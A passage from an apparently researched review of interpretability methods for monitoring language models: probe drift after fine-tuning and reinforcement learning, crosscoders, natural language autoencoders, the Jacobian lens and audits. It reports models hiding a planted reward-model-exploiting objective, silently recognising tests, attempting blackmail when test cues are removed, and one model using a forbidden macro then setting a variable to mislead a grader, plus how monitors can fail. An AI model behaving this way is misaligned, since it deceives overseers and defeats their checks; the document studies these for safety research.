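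Suppose a probe separates honest from deceptive responses. The average activations of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, and the probe's boundary is midway between them, two standard deviations from each. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probe misclassifies 2.3 per cent of each class. Now suppose further training rotates the line between the averages by 60 degrees about its midpoint. Along the old probe's direction, the averages are now only 4 × cos 60° = 2 standard deviations apart. Each is one standard deviation from the boundary, so the old probe misclassifies 15.9 per cent of each class. A refitted probe would again misclassify only 2.3 per cent, because the averages are still four standard deviations apart along the new direction.

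The calculation assumes equal noise in all directions. If training also halved the noise along the old probe's direction, each average would again be two standard deviations from the boundary, and the probe would be as accurate as it was before the turn.

Training could instead move every activation one standard deviation towards the deceptive side without turning anything. The table compares the two changes.

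| Change in the model | Angle between old and refitted probes | AUROC of the old probe | Deceptive responses missed (%) | Honest responses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.998 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Turn | 60° | 0.921 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Shift | 0° | 0.998 | 0.1 | 15.9 |

After the shift, the monitor raises seven times as many false alarms, but neither the angle nor the AUROC has changed.

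When a dictionary fitted to an earlier version of a model is applied to a later version, its reconstruction error rises if the new activations contain something the old latents cannot express. This error is a poor guide to whether the latents keep their meaning, because the dictionary could reconstruct the new activations perfectly with latents that are now active on different texts. Fitting a new dictionary to each version and comparing their latents would not help either, because much of the apparent change would come from differences in the random seed.

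### Features during pretraining

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for several models, or for several checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from different points in its training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) sets out the encoder. For each token, the crosscoder computes a single strength for each latent from the activations of all the checkpoints together:

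zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ¹·x¹ + eᵢ²·x² + … + cᵢ)

Here x¹ and x² are the activations at the first and second checkpoints (the superscripts are labels, not powers), eᵢ¹ and eᵢ² are the latent's reading directions, and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from the same strengths, using separate directions for each checkpoint. If a latent's decoder direction has near-zero length at the first three checkpoints and substantial length at the fourth, the feature probably formed between the third and fourth. The angle between its decoder directions at two later checkpoints shows how far the direction turned.

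*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applied crosscoders to model snapshots from pretraining and found that most features begin to form around a particular point, while more complex patterns emerge later. This fits an earlier account in which a transformer first learns the statistics of its training text and then learns features.

Representations also seem to change much faster early in training than later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in two small Pythia models, features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. By the end of that first 1 per cent, a group of about 50 long-lived features was largely fixed.

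Features can keep changing their meaning after that. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features in other Pythia checkpoints that first detected particular tokens and later detected whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a label from an early checkpoint could become too narrow without the model's scores showing it.

The information available to a probe also improves during training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new truth probes at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. With a million labels, probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

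How well a probe works on later checkpoints depends partly on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's performance on benchmark tasks. One design, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B, while the AUROC of another fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

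Developers usually fit a monitor after pretraining, so the instability of representations early in pretraining does not affect it. That instability would complicate Wentworth's plan to replace a model's goal, because researchers would have to find the desired concept repeatedly while it was still forming.

### From base model to assistant

The 2024 safety case sketch would be much easier to carry out if developers could fit one dictionary to a base model and keep using it after post-training. Connor Kissane and others tested this in 2024. When they applied a dictionary for the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version, it scored 98.85 per cent on loss recovered, compared with 99.01 for a dictionary trained on the chat version, as Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. For the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the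 base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A high score on loss recovered can also hide serious damage, as with GPT-4's dictionary.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning leaves most features relevant but changes when and how strongly they are active. According to Tsatsos, they found that dictionaries trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations 7 to 8 per cent worse. An auditor who reuses a dictionary after fine-tuning would therefore have to check its labels again, even if it still reconstructs activations well.

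The effect of chat training on representations of refusal can differ between models. *Base LLMs refuse too*, also by Kissane and others, reports that base models already refuse some harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training reinforced an existing refusal direction, and a steering vector from the chat model could induce or bypass refusal in the base model. In LLaMA 1 7B, the researchers found evidence that chat training had added different representations of refusal, which a probe fitted to the base model might miss.

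Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, using a set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

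If noise is equal in all directions, a turn of 30 degrees should preserve cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the separation between the classes. The same calculation for the actual turns in the reasoning models gives between 82 and 86 per cent, but the old probes kept between 88 and 98 per cent. Part of the turn may have been in directions that the probes ignore. Directions built from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", mostly turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the turning was not specific to harmfulness.

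*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less favourable results for four monitors on two open models. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC as large. Large drops occurred in about 2 per cent of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and in 43 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57 per cent of tests and probes for refusal in 8 per cent.

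Surprisingly, small LoRA updates did more damage than training on 800,000 samples. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference, since Tsatsos used the layers where base-model directions worked best, while Duan tested six fixed layers. The two studies also tested different concepts. Privacy probes, which Tsatsos did not test, accounted for nearly half of Duan's large drops.

The shift in the earlier example can occur even when AUROC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones, then updated the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In a second set of nine, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, which, if scores follow a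 bell curve, means that harmless prompts scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than before. Yet no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria.

The two sets also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the results don't show which kinds of update are safer, only that a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate directly after every update.

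### Finding what fine-tuning added

A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version should separate the features they share from those new to the chat model. If a latent's decoder vector has substantial length in the chat model but almost none in the base model, chat training may have introduced the feature.

Julian Minder and others found that this inference is often unsafe. As they explain in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look new. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and its true direction has length 1 in the chat model but only 0.1 in the base model. If the crosscoder gives the base direction a length u, that part of the loss is

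(0.1 − u)² + λu

With a penalty weight λ of 0.2 or more, the loss is smallest at u = 0, so the base model's weaker version of the concept disappears from the dictionary. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that chat training had created the concept.

The penalty can also allow one concept to split into two latents. Suppose both models represent the concept with length 1. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared latent and 1 + 1 = 2 for a separate latent in each model, so it doesn't favor the shared one. If the concept splits, the auditor would see one feature lost and another gained, although nothing had changed. Minder and others replaced the penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which limits the number of active latents. Two latents use up more of that limit than one, so training favors keeping the concept together.

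Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is simpler when the fine-tuning is narrow, such as training on one task or planting a single fault. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and compared its activations with the original's. They looked for the directions in which these differences varied most, then used a dictionary for the original model to identify the latents that fine-tuning had disrupted. An auditor might use such traces to infer what a model's fine-tuning was about without seeing the training data. A fault that arose gradually in broad training could leave a much fainter trace, so success on planted faults may overstate how well these comparisons would detect it.

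Probes can still work after a model undergoes narrow fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes for a model's beliefs before fine-tuning and reused them on versions fine-tuned to have quirks, such as a habit of self-promotion. The probes kept their accuracy on statements about unrelated facts and translations. This is evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence about the concepts that the fine-tuning targeted, because a probe can work on general questions and fail on one topic, as Lampinen and colleagues' did.

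### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so a model might learn to deceive if that earned a higher reward. A developer would then need a monitor fitted before this training to still work after it. The 2026 measurements mostly suggest that reinforcement learning changes representations less than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples.

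In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed from their base models. The cosine similarity between their activations and the base models' activations for the same prompt was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models trained on examples. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the scores of probes refitted at each stage of OLMo-2-7B's post-training rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little through preference training and reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim cite unreviewed work on two other models in which most of the gap between old and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage.

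In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, which rewards each answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers to the same question. They then fitted one sparse autoencoder to the pooled activations of 13 checkpoints and tracked the average strength of each latent. Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The latents that became stronger were mostly for arithmetic operators, formatting and the start of new steps, while some latents for the entities and units in a problem became weaker.

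Adding the strengthened directions to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent when the grader required the right format. The fully trained model scored 17.5 per cent. Accuracy with a more lenient grader changed only modestly, so most of the gain came from formatting answers correctly.

This evidence for stability is limited because Du and colleagues held every latent's direction fixed across the checkpoints, so they could measure changes in a latent's strength but not in its direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found large changes in direction. The researchers fitted directions that separate reasoning tasks from memorisation tasks before and after GRPO, and the average cosine between old and new was roughly 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. This is slightly more than in the earlier example. With equal noise, an old probe on classes four standard deviations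 apart would misclassify about 18 per cent of examples. But Tsatsos found the angle to be a poor guide to accuracy, so the old directions may have remained more useful than this suggests.

Behaviour can also change while the information stays readable. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an OLMo-3 model became worse at recalling information from its context, with accuracy falling from 59 to 51 per cent in one condition. Refitted probes for that information showed no trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* cautions that the lack of a trend does not prove the information stayed constant. It also does not show that a probe from the first step would have worked at the last, because the probes were refitted during training.

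All these runs are small, and short ones may miss slower changes. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, accuracy with the lenient grader rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which they interpret as a modest gain in reasoning. Most of the formatting change had happened in the first 50 steps. A developer planning a much longer run has little direct evidence about whether a deception probe built before the run would still work after it.

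### What refitting can and cannot repair

Refitting a probe on labelled data works well when the information is still in the model but has moved. In Duan's tests, probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUROC.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient: a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a similar map restored probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the representations had also changed in other ways.

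Realignment does not necessarily fix the threshold. In the tests by Shire and Kim, the AUROC held up after realignment, but with one kind of map the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored prompts have to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a similar reset worked only with prompts from the population on which developers had originally validated the threshold.

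A loss of detection can also go unnoticed if the developer checks only the false-alarm rate. After the shift in the earlier example, moving the threshold by one standard deviation would restore both error rates to 2.3 per cent. After the 60-degree turn, the averages for honest and deceptive responses are two standard deviations apart along the old direction. To flag only 2.3 per cent of honest responses, the developer would have to set the threshold at the average for deceptive responses, and the monitor would miss half of the deception.

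New labels are easier to get for some concepts than for others. A request for help with a cyber attack is harmful whichever model receives it, so developers can reuse the old labels after an update. Labels for deception may not carry over, because deception depends on what the model believes. If further training changes what the model believes about a fact, a statement that was a lie for the old version may be an honest mistake for the new one. Developers would have to generate new responses and establish again which ones contradict the model's beliefs. Most of the encouraging results on old probes come from tests on harmful requests, which avoid this difficulty.

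Training a model against a readout can make the readout stop tracking the concept it was meant to track, as *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) both discuss.

If a concept first appears during the update, there is no old probe for it. Realignment cannot supply one, because it converts the new activations into those of the old model, which lacked the concept. A crosscoder might give the concept its own latent, but an auditor would still have to find that latent and work out what it represents.

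## Translating activations into plain language

Some researchers now train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in English, instead of labelling latents one by one. They don't have to decide in advance which direction represents deception, or assume that any single direction does. But the description comes from another neural network, so an auditor needs reasons to trust it.

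### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation where the oracle would normally receive a token's embedding and add a question, such as "What language is this text in?" To train the oracle, they need activations whose content they already know, usually from the text that produced them.

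In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles in settings far from their training data. Even narrowly trained oracles could generalise well, and adding classification tasks and a task of predicting nearby text to their training improved them. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play Taboo by leading the user to the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the model's goal.

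A correct answer doesn't show that the oracle read the model's own conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If the text is full of hints about trees, an oracle doing this would answer "tree" whatever else the activation contains. The paper proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

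The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. Given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Their main method avoids this problem because it uses no questions, and it needs activations with known content only at the start.

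### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. The compressed version is a short English text instead of a list of active latents. The system consists of two altered copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
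- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces an activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one under study and adds a learned linear map with a constant.

If h is the original activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor outputs numbers, so it can learn by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients do not pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. The version for open models uses GRPO, which here compares several explanations of the same activation.

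A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text leading up to each activation. They prompt Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This stage leaves 60 to 70 per cent of the variance unexplained. Reinforcement learning reduces that to between 20 and 40 per cent, while a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting point.

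The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left a similar share unexplained, at most 35 per cent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, which also discards any information in its original length.

### Why a false description can score well

The reward depends on how much an explanation helps the reconstructor, and a false explanation can help. Suppose the phrase "Korean court history" leads to an error of 0.30, and adding the name of a king who never appears in the text reduces it to 0.25, because the name steers the reconstructor towards the right period. The false explanation would earn the higher reward. A false claim that did not affect the error would not lower the reward.

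Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar patterns when they checked claims about the text itself. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims relevant to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated false ones, though these averages were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

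The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of paragraphs. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But in early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose, and the researchers think enough further training could produce a code.

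A more serious objection is that a verbalizer can invent plausible thoughts that the original model did not have. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation about an affair and a planned shutdown that the scene is a safety test, even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could describe structure that is absent from the activation, but speculate that a single activation gives it less to reason from than a whole conversation would.

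They trust themes more than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens more than claims that appear once. Both rules worked for claims about the text, which they could check. Claims about reasoning are harder to check, and looking for recurrence would not expose a mistaken inference that the verbalizer repeats at every token.

Some of the verbalizer's explanations have led researchers to evidence outside the tool. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. This strongly supports their suspicion, because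 the data existed whether or not the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

The researchers also edited explanations to steer the model. Opus was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words to match. They then passed the original and edited explanations to the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time. But this tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer, since the difference between a text about mice and one about rabbits might steer the model towards "mouse" even if it had planned no rhyme.

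### Looking for unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each, and had another model judge whether any of the explanations referred to a test. That model agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 explanations.

Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often a model's activations, translated into text, suggested that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26 per cent on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai. Opus never stated a suspicion in the destructive-actions test. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those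 ten the model never mentioned being in a test.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering Opus towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

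These checks make it likely that the explanations track something about tests, but it is less clear that this is always suspicion of being tested. For example, the judge counted an explanation that called a problem "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it was being tested, and rewriting the problem to be more realistic would remove the format too.

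The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If explanations were independent and only 0.6 per cent of them mentioned a test, sampling 50 per response would flag 26 per cent of responses:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations indicated suspicion of being tested less often than the model's own words did. Even explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

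### An audit without the training data

In a separate experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use the tool to audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had trained this version on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor's task was to discover that the model had learned that these habits exploited biases in reward models.

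According to Anthropic, auditors with the natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general text revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

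A 15 per cent success rate could be useful for generating hypotheses. Ten independent audits would have about an 80 per cent chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, though somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the failures.

Two features of the test probably helped the verbalizer. It started as a copy of the suspect, so its weights already contained some information about the Oxford study, and it may have drawn on that information instead of reading the study from an activation. The resulting explanation would still help an auditor, but it would not show what the suspect was representing at that moment. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from a later layer named particular biases but not the underlying idea, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model might not know which layer to read.

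Access to the right data could make the tool unnecessary. Auditors who could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents, did well by searching it and gained nothing from the explanations.

Continuous monitoring would take too much compute. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens of text. The explanations are better suited to investigating a few suspicious passages, and Anthropic has used them this way in audits before releasing models. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader.

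### The Jacobian lens

Using the model's own layers to translate an activation into words takes much less compute. The older logit lens applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works poorly in earlier layers, where the model encodes information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a matrix that corrects for this difference.

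A Jacobian lists how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation at one layer and position, and the output is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The researchers compute this matrix for many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average, J. If γ(y) is the model's output vector for token y, the lens gives that token a score of roughly

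γ(y)·(Jh)

and ranks the vocabulary by score. Each token therefore has a fixed direction at each layer, Jᵀγ(y), and the lens is a linear readout.

Averaging over texts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single text. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in every text, but raises the score for "eight" only in the one text in 100 that contains a question about legs, by 2. The average effects are 0.4 and 0.02, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

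At any position, only a few of these token directions are strongly active. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of them, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths. Without a limit on the number of directions, they could be combined to produce any activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

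They compare this small part to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory that says the brain makes a limited selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

### Testing the J-space

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider component for the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

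These swaps show that the lens directions affect reasoning, but other directions might work as well. The researchers therefore found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

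Like a sparse dictionary, a natural language autoencoder could therefore omit the small part of an activation that drives a decision and still score well.

The lens also showed possible reasons why Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the blackmail test. As the model read the scenario, the readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Deleting the directions for a list of words about tests and fiction reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 responses to 13. In most of the altered responses the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explained only part of its good behaviour. A plan to make safety tests valid requires this kind of intervention.

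Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the lens to the model that exploits reward-model biases. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 on all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens found neither word. However, the researchers already knew which words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among less informative words such as "assistant" and "chat".

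### What the lens leaves out, and the J++ version

A list of single tokens is a limited description of an activation. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a readout of "user", "model" and "deceive" would not show who was deceiving whom. Some readouts make no sense to people, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

An experimental extension called the oracle lens produces phrases instead. Like a natural language autoencoder, it has one network that writes text and another that turns text into vectors, but the second network is trained first and then frozen. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the lens invents less because the two networks can't adapt to each other's errors. It accounts for only 31 per cent of the variance in the rescaled activations.

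In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved lens called J++ in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy Jacobians, which spoil a simple average. J++ groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes how the gradients are computed and filters out spurious words. In their tests, which they describe as preliminary, J++ showed the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. J++ still uses one linear map per layer, so it can't read information that requires a nonlinear map to decode.

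### Which of the five claims remain

The table compares what each method assumes.

| Claim | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Sparsity | Drops it | Drops it, but limits the length of the text | Keeps it for the J-space |
| Coverage | Drops it: answers only the questions people ask | Replaces it with a measured reconstruction error | Narrows it to concepts the model can express in single tokens |
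| Uniqueness | Replaces it with agreement between reworded questions | Replaces it with agreement between explanations | Keeps it for the matrix, if auditors use the same texts |
| Stability | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it across contexts, but is cheap to recompute after training |

The first two methods could in principle read circles, curves or even an onion code, but an auditor has to assume that the reader is faithful, meaning that its output describes what the activation contains and adds nothing else. Linear probes are less able to add information, although they can still detect the wrong property. Stability also depends on two networks, because the reader was trained on activations from a particular model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

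After an update, developers can compute a new matrix for the lens without labels, and a matrix computed from only ten texts beat the older lenses. But the same matrix has to be used in every context, and the words it returns for a deception may differ between conversations.

### Computation that never becomes words

Models do some of their work without using the J-space. After the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Similarly, no numbers appeared in the lens while the model wrapped text at the right width, and swapping the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer.

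The model therefore already represented the character count, but in a form that the lens did not show until a question required it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour could likewise become automatic with enough training and bypass the J-space, in which case a monitor that searched the lens output for words such as "trick" would find nothing.

A natural language autoencoder might still describe such information, since it reads the whole activation. But a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to state its own trigger even when other techniques can detect it. They don't know whether their method would find the trigger. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the same model and could have the same limitation.

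## What audits have found, and how developers changed their plans

An audit can succeed with tools that miss most of a model's computation, because one good clue may be enough. Researchers with a partial view of a model's internals have uncovered a planted objective, exposed a misleading test result and helped explain misbehaviour. Two leading interpretability teams have since shifted their work from trying to understand whole models to uses like these.

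### Four teams and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim, then tested whether auditors who had been told nothing about the aim could find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same model to test natural language autoencoders. The model exploited the 47 reward-model biases it was trained to exploit and also the five that its training documents only described. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

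Four teams investigated the model. Two could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found latents related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective. A third team had no sparse autoencoder but could read the training data and make the model continue any text. It wrote the start of a private note in the model's voice, planning what to leave out of a reply, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through the ordinary interface and failed to find the objective.

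A sparse autoencoder was therefore helpful but not necessary. The game doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped, because the losing team also lacked the training data and direct access to the model. When Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques without keeping the objective secret, searching the training data and examining autoencoder latents worked best. Keyword searches worked only for people who already knew what to look for. Having the model write as a character other than the assistant was also promising, since it had the same knowledge in those roles but was less likely to hide it.

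Planting the objective through documents probably made the audit easier. If a model had instead learned its objective from thousands of slightly faulty rewards, there might be no text describing it for auditors to find.

### A perfect score on a safety test

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only when observed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers addressed this. They took the difference between the model's activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference vector while the model took the tests again, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent.

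The true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 8 per cent. Let s be the share of runs in which the model still recognises the test despite the steering, m the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise one, and d the extra misbehaviour that comes from disturbing the activations. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test,

measured rate = (1 − s) × m + d

A measured rate of 8 per cent fits m = 16 per cent if the steering worked in only half of the runs and did no other damage. It also fits m = 3 per cent if the steering always worked but the disturbance it caused added 5 percentage points.

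Control vectors help to estimate d. Researchers subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction and run the same tests. If random vectors also raised misbehaviour to 8 per cent, the original result would not be evidence about test recognition. If they left it near zero, general damage would be an unlikely cause. But in thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it may do less damage than a meaningful vector of equal length. Vectors for meaningful but unrelated concepts are a stricter control.

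Those controls don't rule out other explanations. The two kinds of prompt may also differ in whether someone is watching or how much caution seems appropriate, so subtracting the difference could make the model less cautious without changing whether it treats the situation as real. The later experiment with the Jacobian lens makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one vector, since deleting directions for tests and fiction also led Sonnet 4.5 to attempt blackmail in some runs. That experiment is also ambiguous, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may behave differently for reasons unrelated to testing.

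Nanda considers the steering work important and points out that attempts at complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to it. The steering work required one direction that affected behaviour in one set of tests. The researchers didn't need to know what else the model represented, or whether another method would have found the same direction.

### Internal evidence in a system card

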